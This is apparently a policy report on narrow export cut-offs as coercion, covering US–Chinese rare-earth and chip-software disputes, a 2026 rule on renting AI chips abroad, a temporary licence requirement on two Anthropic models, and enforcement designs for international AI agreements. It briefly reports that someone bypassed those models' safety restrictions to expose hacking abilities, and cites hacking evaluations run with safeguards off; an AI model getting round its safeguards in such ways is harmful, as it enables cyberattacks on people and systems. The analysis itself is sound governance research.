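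The matching dates make the threat unusually clear. If the United States lets the affiliates rule return, it should expect China's October controls to return as well. Each government has already published the measure it would use and can avoid the other's by keeping its own suspended.

### What moved Washington?

The affiliates rule is the strongest evidence in this report that a narrow cut-off can change a major power's policy. The United States adopted the rule, China retaliated ten days later, and within about six weeks the rule was on hold, where it remained a year later. American policy had already changed greatly by the June talks, when Washington was newly willing to negotiate over export controls, as Beijing had long wanted. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* attributed this willingness to American dependence on rare earths.

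Other explanations have some force. Trump also wanted soybean sales, action on fentanyl and a successful summit. The October tariff threat may have pushed China to compromise, since China also suspended its new controls. But compared with early September, before either autumn measure, the United States had cut a tariff and suspended the affiliates rule, while China's April licensing requirements remained. China's main new promises concerned fentanyl, farm purchases and easier licensing. The truce was certainly not an American victory and looks like a moderate gain for Beijing.

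Analysts disagreed about whether China had handled the dispute well. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) thought retaliating might have given China more leverage than holding back would have. It also suggested that the delays to European orders might have been a deliberate warning to the EU against joining American trade measures. Junhua Zhang's *The U.S.-China rare earths gambit*, published by GIS Reports, described Xi as meeting conciliation with conciliation and escalation with greater resolve. If Zhang is right, a sender that tries to punish Chinese retaliation is likely to provoke more of it, as Trump did in April.

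Miquel Vila (2025), a political risk consultant, expected China's October controls to backfire. Vila argued that Beijing had hoped to make Trump back down but might have prompted the United States to treat independent supply as a national mission. Trump did back down on the affiliates rule within weeks, so the pressure worked in the short run, but Vila may still be right about the longer run. Alvin Camba (2026) similarly argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that American semiconductor controls will outlast China's rare-earth weapon.

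China's leverage from rare earths also had limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2025 that the United States would not trade AI chips for rare earths. Lutnick's later comments about the H20 suggest that it did, but Washington kept its ban on Nvidia's best chips. The United States gave up measures it had adopted recently or did not value highly. China has not yet shown that it can use rare earths to end a policy that Washington considers essential.

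Japan's experience is also a reason for caution about what such controls can achieve. In January 2026 China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about a crisis over Taiwan. Japanese finance ministry figures cited in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) show that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82 per cent in the first half of the year, to 13 tonnes, and its yttrium imports by 74 per cent, to 204 tonnes. In October Japanese officials warned of yttrium shortages within months and sought American help to persuade Beijing, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). China was still defending the restrictions, so nine months of pressure had apparently not secured whatever it wanted from Japan.

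### Retaliation and the sender's worst dependence

Narrowing a measure reduces the sender's direct cost, but it does not reduce the cost of retaliation unless the target also retaliates more gently. A target can choose its retaliation by the criterion that Hausmann and colleagues applied to Russia, the most damage for each dollar of exports given up. For China, the exports that best meet this criterion are rare earths, gallium and similar materials. China has restricted them in response to American measures that had nothing to do with minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after Washington extended its controls on chipmaking tools, and it responded to the affiliates rule with restrictions on rare earths.

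The possible losses are far larger than the original trade. The IEA estimates that full use of the October 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, including more than $3 trillion in the car industry. It estimates potential direct losses of more than $1.5 trillion for the United States alone, several hundred times the three software companies' annual sales in China. Actual losses would almost certainly be lower, because the estimate covers the full value of products that depend on these materials, and companies would use up stocks, obtain some licences and redesign some products. But even one thousandth of the American figure would be $1.5 billion, nearly nine times what the United States spends on imported rare-earth compounds and metals.

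Retaliation can defeat a threat even when carrying it out would directly cost the sender little, as in the first section's worked example. The United States could afford the direct cost of the affiliates rule, but evidently did not want to bear both that cost and China's response. It would have faced the same danger with a rule half as broad. A sender should therefore examine its own imports before estimating how much it would lose by stopping exports.

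China also takes a risk when it retaliates. It loses few sales by withholding rare earths, but it gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers. The Singapore school of international studies RSIS (2026) argues that Beijing has used the controls cautiously because it knows that overuse would speed up decoupling and weaken its long-term leverage. This would explain why China delays licences and suspends its harshest rules instead of imposing a complete ban. China might be less restrained in a dispute over something it considered vital.

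A sender can prepare for such retaliation by stockpiling. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could together stockpile enough magnet rare earths to cover a year of exposed imports, at a net operating cost of about $200 million. That is far less than the losses the stockpile would guard against. Chinese retaliation would do much less harm to the United States for a year, though the country would still depend on Chinese supplies.

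### How fast can each side find substitutes?

Both governments have responded to the dispute by trying to remove the other's leverage. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia helped reduce China's share of refined rare earths from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025. The IEA projects that it will fall to 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. In the terms of the Russian analysis, losing the main supplier would still be very painful.

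Building a supply of magnets outside China will take longer. Existing mines and plants outside China, with their planned expansions, would meet about half of non-Chinese demand for mined material in 2035, a quarter for refined material and well under a fifth for magnets. New projects would narrow these gaps, but planned magnet production amounts to only a third of expected mine output. A country could therefore mine its own rare earths and still have to send them to China for processing.

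The IEA puts the investment needed over the next decade at about $60 billion. New producers also need specialised processing equipment, which few companies outside China make and which can take several years to arrive. Mines produce large amounts of cheap cerium and lanthanum along with the valuable magnet metals, so a new producer has to sell those too. A non-Chinese refinery may lose its customers if China resumes cheap exports, so investors are cautious unless governments guarantee a price or a buyer.

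Reducing demand for rare earths may be quicker than expanding mining. After China briefly cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan's government and companies reduced the country's demand by 30 per cent from its 2010 level. However, Japan was still short of dysprosium and yttrium in 2026, after about 15 years of preparation. American buyers who began preparing in earnest in 2025 are unlikely to be free of such shortages by 2030.

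China's dependence on foreign design software is also unlikely to end soon. Chinese suppliers had less than 10 per cent of their home market when the ban began, and their tools have to work with the manufacturing processes of the factories that will make the chips. Chip designers risk expensive mistakes if they switch. But replacing software doesn't require new mines or refineries, and a Chinese company can adopt a domestic tool for one stage of its work while keeping American tools for the rest. The ban gave Chinese companies a strong reason to start doing this, and when it was lifted after six weeks, they could look for alternatives while still using the American software.

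## Cloud computing and access to AI models, 2026

The 2025 software ban lasted six weeks, too short to do Chinese chip designers much harm. Six weeks without rented computing power would be more serious, because the customer doesn't own the chips and loses access to them as soon as the data centre closes its account. A developer can cut off access to an AI model that runs on its servers just as quickly. The United States restricted both kinds of access in 2026, but did not ask China for anything in return for lifting either restriction.

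### Why renting was legal

American export rules deal mainly with goods, software and technical data that cross a border. In January 2009 BIS, the export-control bureau, issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside those rules, and it confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. According to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chinese companies could legally rent even Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, though no one could legally sell them those chips in China.

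Distance is only a small handicap for training, because the developer uploads its data and code, waits weeks or months, and downloads the finished model.

A Chinese company could also set up a foreign subsidiary to buy the chips. BIS had required a licence for such sales since November 2023, but the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025. When the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. Exporters need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. "Bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.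 The guidance did not define "bona fide" or restrict renting.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to require licences for the remote use of controlled chips. In November BIS restricted the renting of these chips under its existing powers.

### A limit of about 760 chips

BIS issued an interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is the fullest summary. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than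 12 million TPP, the measure of computing power that BIS uses for its chip limits.

The limit equals roughly 760 H200s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each, or about 330 of the newer B200s or 5,000 of the weaker H20s. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s and would together come to about 32 million TPP. It could have rented only about a third of that cluster without putting the data centre over the limit, and the training would have taken nearly three times as long.

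Data centres count together towards the limit if their operator has networked them to share work as a single system, so splitting one cluster between two connected buildings does not avoid it. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. That would suit inference, because separate machines can each answer different users, but training one large model is much harder to divide in this way.

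The rule restricts renting indirectly, through the chips, so BIS can leave much of its 2009 opinion standing. A data centre that took delivery of its chips for another purpose also needs a licence before it switches them to Chinese customers above the limit. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat to the host is narrow, with a clear demand and a deadline, and it is strong because a data centre that can't buy new chips soon falls behind its competitors.

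The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to anyone in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are at high risk of being diverted to China. Operators with American headquarters are exempt but must file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption appears to cover only this second licence requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could import chips without a licence but would still need permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

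A separate exemption applies to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for each user, if the operator meets reporting and due-diligence conditions. It probably covers much of the computing that Chinese shopping and social media companies do abroad.

The rule applies to exports, so it does not seem to restrict chips in data centres inside the United States. Four days before BIS issued the rule, a group of senators had asked the Commerce Department to address both remote access and American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

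### Who bears the cost

There is no good public estimate of what the rule will cost. BIS did not say how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), so even the size of the trade is uncertain.

If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, an assumed but not unreasonable price, and is always in use, 760 of them bring in about $20 million a year. At that rate, a host with 20,000 rented to Chinese companies would have about $525 million a year at stake. It could rent the chips to other customers, and should find some while computing power is scarce, but a local operator that built its business around Chinese demand may have to accept lower prices.

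Nvidia loses little as long as it can sell every chip it makes. American cloud companies may even gain, since their local competitors in the five countries must now wait for licences. The direct cost to the United States is therefore probably very small, perhaps smaller than that of the ban on selling chips to China. Much of the cost falls on the host countries. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after BIS issued it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

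The host countries are less able to resist than European governments were over the Soviet pipeline, because they need a steady supply of American chips. Besides the loss of chips, Washington has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Stan. Imposing them would start a broader dispute with a third country over a narrow measure against China.

Chinese renters lose access to chips that they cannot buy. For them the cost depends on what else they can use.

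### Megaspeed and the disagreement in Washington

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

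Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Senior House Democrats then asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. They wanted documents by 1 December. The Justice Department's public statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

Exporters have difficulty relying on a customer's address, because the case is about where chips physically went and the new rule is about who uses them. Calls for tighter chip controls grew after Huang left.

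The Trump administration did not appear united on the rule. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as Commerce's own work, which might help the department answer its critics. But BIS (2026), which is part of Commerce, said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

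On 20 November President Trump said that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" because China would take them all. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them, but gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his officials. His own rule contains no such ban, and it exempts American operators in the five countries from the new licence. A host or a Chinese renter would have had good reason to be confused about American policy. The inconsistency between the statement and the rule makes further restrictions more likely, but also makes it harder to believe that any particular one will last.

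### China's warning

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule is denial rather than coercion, because no change in Chinese policy would lift it. The commerce ministry's warning is closer to coercion, though it does not specify the countermeasures.

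There was no sign by early December that China had carried out this threat. In 2025 it had answered the affiliates rule within ten days. On 24 November, a week after the warning, it instead relaxed its export controls by extending the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Beijing may have wanted to protect the truce, especially as Xi was about to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. It may also have judged that the rule would do little harm. Or it may have been waiting. China's suspensions of its rare-earth and minerals controls both expire in January 2027, before the American deadline for existing data centres. If the talks went badly, China could let either set of controls return before most of its companies had lost any computing power. We can therefore infer little from its restraint up to December about whether it will retaliate.

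### Switching off a model

A government can also restrict access to the finished model instead of the chips. In a letter to the American AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could receive either of the company's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that someone had bypassed the models' safety restrictions, exposing their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

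The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). A second letter on 26 June exempted the company's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable returned to foreign users the next day with tighter safeguards.

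Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski regarded this as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. It was hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier position that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export. The government published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost a tool they were using, usually with no right to compensation. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

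The order was poorly targeted as a sanction. It named two products but cut off American customers along with foreign ones, because the supplier could not tell them apart. To use model access against one country, a sender would need reliable identity checks in place beforehand. Even then, customers could get around the checks through resellers, foreign subsidiaries or borrowed accounts.

The order shows how fast this kind of measure works. Within 18 days the government had cut off access, reviewed its concerns and lifted the controls, and the model became available again with changes. But the company that changed its behaviour was American and bound by American law. No foreign government had to concede anything, so the episode provides little evidence of whether one would.

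China in particular has little to lose from a threat to cut off American AI models, because the leading American developers already decline to offer them in mainland China. A government cannot threaten to withdraw a service that it already prohibits or that its companies do not sell.

The November rule abolished the special export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the files that make up an advanced model. Commerce still has the power it used in June, which rests on older law.

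### How soon each cut-off hurts

The inputs in this report differ most in what the target still has on the day after a ban:

| Input | What keeps working | When the loss starts to hurt | How soon the sender can restore supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Every installed machine | After a year or more | Slowly, since machines take months to build and install |
| AI chips | Every delivered chip | After some months, as needs outgrow the stock | Weeks or months, depending on production |
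| Servicing of lithography machines | Machines in good repair | Probably within months | Once engineers and parts arrive |
| Chip-design software | Installed copies, until their licences run out | Within weeks or months | Within days |
| Rented computing | Only what the customer has downloaded | At once | Within hours, if the host has not let the chips to someone else |
| Access to a model | Only the model's past output | At once | Within about a day |

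The sooner a sanction does harm, the less time the target must expect it to last before conceding makes sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conceding would do the target 20 units of harm and that a lack of computing power does 2.5 units a month. If the sender bans chip sales, the target's existing stocks prevent any harm for the first six months, so it should concede only if it expects the ban to last more than 14 months. If the sender cuts off an equal amount of rented computing, the harm begins immediately, and the target should concede if it expects the cut-off to last more than eight months. If the sender has a reputation for reversing itself, the target is more likely to believe that it will persist for eight months than for 14.

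Restrictions on cloud access are easy to reimpose, which makes it safer for the sender to lift them and easier for the target to believe that it will. If Washington rewards a concession by selling China 100,000 chips, China keeps them even if it later breaks its promise. If China instead rents the same chips in Malaysia, they stay there, and Washington can expand access in stages as China complies and withdraw it after a violation.

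Renting can also give the sender information. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish between using a central position in a network to cut an adversary off and using it to watch what passes through. A cloud company knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, while nobody knows this about the users of smuggled chips, so a sender that cuts a customer off loses that information.

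These advantages depend on who controls the service. The American government can give orders to an American cloud company, but a Malaysian operator could keep serving its Chinese customers at the risk of losing future chip supplies. The November rule gives existing services 90 days, so it does not provide for a sudden cut-off. However, it favours American operators in the five countries, which may increase the share of computing there that Washington could stop quickly.

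Easy restoration of access also has a drawback. The target knows that a ban a president can lift in an afternoon is easy to trade away when retaliation starts to hurt.

### Open-weight models and domestic clouds

A fast cut-off gives the target no time to find a substitute, so its effect depends on whether the target already has one. China already has open-weight models to use if it loses access to others. Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make up the model, so anyone with enough chips can run it, and no one can switch off a downloaded copy. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

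A week later the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a comparison of its hacking abilities with those of leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model gained full control of the target program | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
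| Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. The tests also measured only hacking, which is a demanding ability. Still, the results suggest that an open-weight model was a poor replacement for the best closed model on the hardest tasks, but could do some of the same work. Someone who lost access to American models and switched to Chinese ones would fall back by roughly the gap between the two countries' best models, which is six to nine months according to estimates cited by the senators.

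Other countries would be more exposed because their fallback is also foreign. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models. They compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States ran GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis. That threat was enough to make Russia, China and even US allies in Europe pay for their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

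Running an open-weight model still takes chips. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding a single copy takes about 20 of them, not counting the memory that each user's session needs. The rule's limit is 760 chips, so a Chinese company could rent enough abroad to run dozens of copies without anyone needing a licence. The rule is a much greater obstacle to training the next such model.

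Chinese companies that can't rent computing power abroad can turn to a Chinese cloud such as Alibaba's or Huawei's. These clouds are short of good chips, so a company that moves its work home from Malaysia takes capacity from someone else. But Beijing has been keeping some 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, enough to fill almost 800 clusters of the size the American rule allows. Releasing them would make up for a large amount of lost rental, though they would not fully replace the best rented chips, because a B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H200. As long as these H200s are available, a threat to end Chinese renting abroad has limited force.

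The threat also works only if Chinese companies are renting a lot of computing power when Washington makes it. If BIS refuses most licences after February 2027, it will deny China some computing power but have little left to withdraw. It could instead grant licences for a few months at a time and tie renewal to a stated condition. China would gain computing power in the meantime, and Chinese companies might choose not to depend on it after two American models became unavailable in June.

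## Proposals to use narrow cut-offs as a penalty in AI agreements

For most of the period since 2022, China could do nothing to get the American controls on AI chips lifted. Several proposals for international AI agreements would instead let a state buy chips, chipmaking tools or cloud computing as long as it kept within agreed limits, and cut it off if it broke them. No government has adopted any of these proposals, so we can judge them only by their design and by how similar cut-offs have worked.

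### Who would cut off whom

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI companies meets a common standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that fail international safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", controls meant to prevent training runs above a certain size. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*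 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt to work on AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task.

| Proposal | Who imposes the cut-off | On what finding | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certified states, under their own laws | The organisation has not certified the country | The organisation certifies it |
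| Belfield | Member states, including the main chip producers | The country does not comply with an international agency's safeguards | Members reassess once it complies |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | National export agencies, under multilateral rules | A buyer resells chips without permission, misreports their use or stockpiles too many | No stated condition |
| Scher and colleagues | Member states, when a US–Chinese council calls for sanctions or on their own evidence | A violation, or credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | Military action must stop once the threat has ended, but sanctions have no stated condition |

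To make sure states carry out the penalty, Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should keep its own certificate only if it writes the trade restrictions into its laws. A government would then have to act to spare a violator. They also warn that if a state with a large market left the scheme, others might follow.

Only one of the scheme's two penalties is narrow, the ban on exporting chips and other AI inputs to a violator. Certified states would also refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from that state. As companies use AI in more of their work, this import ban could grow to cover most of what the violator sells, and it would then have the credibility problem of any broad measure. The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services, so a state would not lose its certificate over a military project.

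The penalties that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose fall mainly on companies. A multilateral body would decide which chips to control and how many each class of buyer could have. National agencies would grant or refuse licences, and countries would cap their own chip production, much as OPEC members do with oil. Companies that cheated could pay fines or lose access to chip-design software and firmware updates, and governments could also withhold ASML's machines from violators. These penalties would work better against a rogue company than against a government that had ordered the violation.

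Work from 2026 has treated cut-offs more as prevention than as punishment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals but leaves out penalties. Three of the eight include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment, and one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that buyers will get around any single point of control. It suggests combining limits on training with checks on who uses advanced models and who rents computing power.

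### A ban already in force cannot punish

A cut-off deters a violation only if the target would otherwise keep the supply. American controls already apply to chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes, so the United States has much less left to take away from China.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing all foreign AI chips, tools and cloud services would do China 25 units of harm, and that existing bans already do 19 of these, so a complete cut-off would add only 6. If complying with an agreement would do China 20 units of harm, it would not comply just to avoid another 6, even if it were certain that the threat would be carried out. If all of this trade were still open, the same cut-off would do 25 units of harm, and complying would be worthwhile.

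An agreement that relies on this penalty must therefore first restore some of the supply. Belfield makes this point in response to the charge that his scheme is hostile to China. He argues that the current controls cut China off whatever it does, while a Secure Chips Agreement would at least give it a way to get them loosened. But he thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely at first, which would leave the problem unsolved.

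One objection is that chips sold as a reward for compliance can later be used to train a forbidden model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* raises a similar worry about the H200 sales, which increase the number of high-end chips in China. The problem is worse for inputs that last longer. A country that imports 100,000 chips a year, each lasting four years, will eventually have 400,000 working chips, and a year after a ban it will still have 300,000. If it rents 400,000 chips abroad instead, it can lose access to all of them in a day.

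The MIRI draft treats chips and chipmaking equipment differently. Chip sales between members are presumed approved because chips last only a few years. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of every council member, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The council could also cap chip production to stop any member from accumulating enough chips to race ahead after leaving.

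Belfield is less worried about stockpiling because chips go out of date so quickly that a company has to keep buying to stay at the frontier. This is a good argument while the frontier is moving, but it is much weaker under an agreement that stops progress, because a violator then only has to exceed a fixed limit, which it can do with old chips. The chips that members already own therefore become more dangerous as the agreement gets stricter.

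Conditional supply also makes the penalty more expensive for the sender. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers peaked at $25 billion a year, and the American economy could easily bear losing that much. But Nvidia would have far more reason to lobby against a cut-off than it has now, when China provides about 2 per cent of its sales. Renting chips to China instead of selling them would reduce the risk of stockpiling, but it would not reduce suppliers' losses from a cut-off unless they could find other customers.

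### One violation, worked through

Suppose an agreement keeps all these inputs open to China and adopts MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ calculations per training run. China then starts a run of 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the limit, on 100,000 H200 chips. The run would take about 117 days if the chips reached half their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assume for similar chips.

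Before other states can impose a cut-off, they have to detect the violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a country breaking a ban on large training runs would hide it, for example by splitting the work among many data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect a site with about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones. One hidden site of about that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in the same 117 days. Once another state raises a concern, the MIRI draft gives the accused state five days to explain itself.

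Suppose China rents half of the 100,000 chips abroad and can train across both sites. If the hosts close its accounts on day 30, the remaining 87 days of work take 174 days at half speed, and the run finishes on day 204 instead of day 117. If they close the accounts on day 90, it finishes only 27 days late. China could avoid most of the delay by taking 50,000 chips from its own commercial data centres. That is less than 5 per cent of the 1.12 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report as Chinese-owned, though some of those may not be as good.

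The other inputs would do little to this run but could affect later ones:

| Cut-off | Within a month | Within a year | Within three years | Annual sales the suppliers could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Slows the run | China moves the work home and other users go short | A lasting shortage if China cannot make or smuggle enough chips | Uncertain, and hosts may find other customers |
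| AI chips | No effect | Makes a much larger follow-up run difficult | Old chips fail or fall behind | About $25 billion at Nvidia's past peak |
| Chip-design software | No effect | Delays new Chinese chips | Chinese tools replace part of it | About $2.6 billion |
| Lithography machines and servicing | No effect | Machines start to fail if servicing stops | Chip production falls well short of plans | About €9 billion for ASML |

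China could also retaliate with rare earths, which might cost the senders more than all the lost sales in the table.

Whether these penalties deter China depends on what it hopes to gain by finishing first. Suppose it values success at 100 and puts its chance of success at 30 per cent. The expected gain is 30, so a loss of 25 from the cut-off is not enough to deter it. But if losing rented chips also gives rivals time to catch up and reduces that chance to 20 per cent, the expected gain falls to 20, which is less than the loss. A cut-off can therefore deter by delaying the violator as well as by harming it directly.

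Winning might also free China from the penalty, perhaps because its new model helps it design better chips or because other states want access to the model. China would then suffer the cut-off only if it failed. At a 20 per cent chance of success, the expected loss is 80 per cent of 25, or 20, which equals the expected gain, so any larger prize would make the violation worthwhile.

Scher and colleagues would dispute that there is anything to win, since they think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. A government that shared this view would have little reason to violate the agreement. The penalty therefore has to deter governments that disagree and think they can win, which are the hardest to deter with a loss of trade.

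### When the violator is a chief supplier

Narrow cut-offs are strongest when the United States and China impose them together on a third country. MIRI argues in a follow-up post that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter countries outside the agreement. Few countries could replace both American and Chinese supplies. But if either the United States or China breaks the agreement, the coalition loses one of its main suppliers.

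The United States would be especially hard to punish. It designs most AI chips, hosts most of the world's known AI computing power, and is home to the largest cloud companies. Still, it depends on TSMC for processors and specialised packaging, on ASML for lithography machines, and partly on two South Korean companies for fast memory. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could together stop most of the growth in American computing power, but they could not stop the United States from using chips it has already installed.

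Imposing the measure would also do serious harm to these states. American companies buy most of Nvidia's chips, so Taiwan would lose much of TSMC's AI business. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, and ASML needs American parts. Washington would have good reason to doubt that they would carry out such a threat. Belfield counts it as a strength of his plan that every key supplier is in the United States or an allied country, but this also makes the plan a far greater threat to China than to the United States.

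China would be more willing to impose a cut-off. Its restrictions on rare earths helped get a new American export rule suspended in 2025, but a government that thought it was about to win a race for superintelligence would probably put up with a shortage of magnets, which would also hurt carmakers much sooner than data centres.

If China were the violator, the United States and its allies could impose every cut-off in the table. Their recent quarrels over lithography suggest they would struggle to agree on this, though a clear violation of a treaty they had all signed should make agreement easier.

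A further problem with the MIRI draft is that its council needs consensus to act, so either of the two leading members can block a finding against itself. Other states could still act on their own evidence, but they would have no collective verdict to justify it. Each leading member can also apply pressure by refusing consent for chipmaking equipment or by vetoing decisions of the technical body that authorises chip shipments. The United States could therefore stop supplies to China without proving a violation. It could also do so for commercial reasons, so China could not be sure that complying would keep its supply open.

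Scher and colleagues mention several ways to threaten a supplier but leave them out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's AI chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. States could also move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them after a violation. These measures would affect chips already in use, so they would work faster than a ban on sales. In principle, they would work against the United States as well as China.

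Locks built into chips are not ready to enforce an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of enforcement among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the locks. Scher and colleagues think that engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Both sides would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the locks, which would be hard because American companies design most of the chips.

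### A first step, or too weak?

Under the MIRI draft, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come before sabotage, the seizure of chips or air strikes on data centres.

There are good reasons to start with a narrow cut-off. Evidence of a violation will often be ambiguous, and governments can restore a chip supply after a mistake but cannot undo an air strike. Allies are also more likely to agree to a measure that costs them little. If the target keeps training after losing its cloud access and chip orders, it is unlikely to have broken the limit by accident. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. However, few treaties have required a major power to give up something it considered decisive.

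Critics can point out that a single training run may end before most of these penalties begin to hurt. While other states waited for a chip ban to work, the violator could finish its model or move its chips to hidden sites. Choosing the cheapest penalty might also suggest that the senders were unwilling to go further. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons under UN sanctions. Their draft lets states skip the early steps in an emergency, and a forbidden run with four months left would surely count as one.

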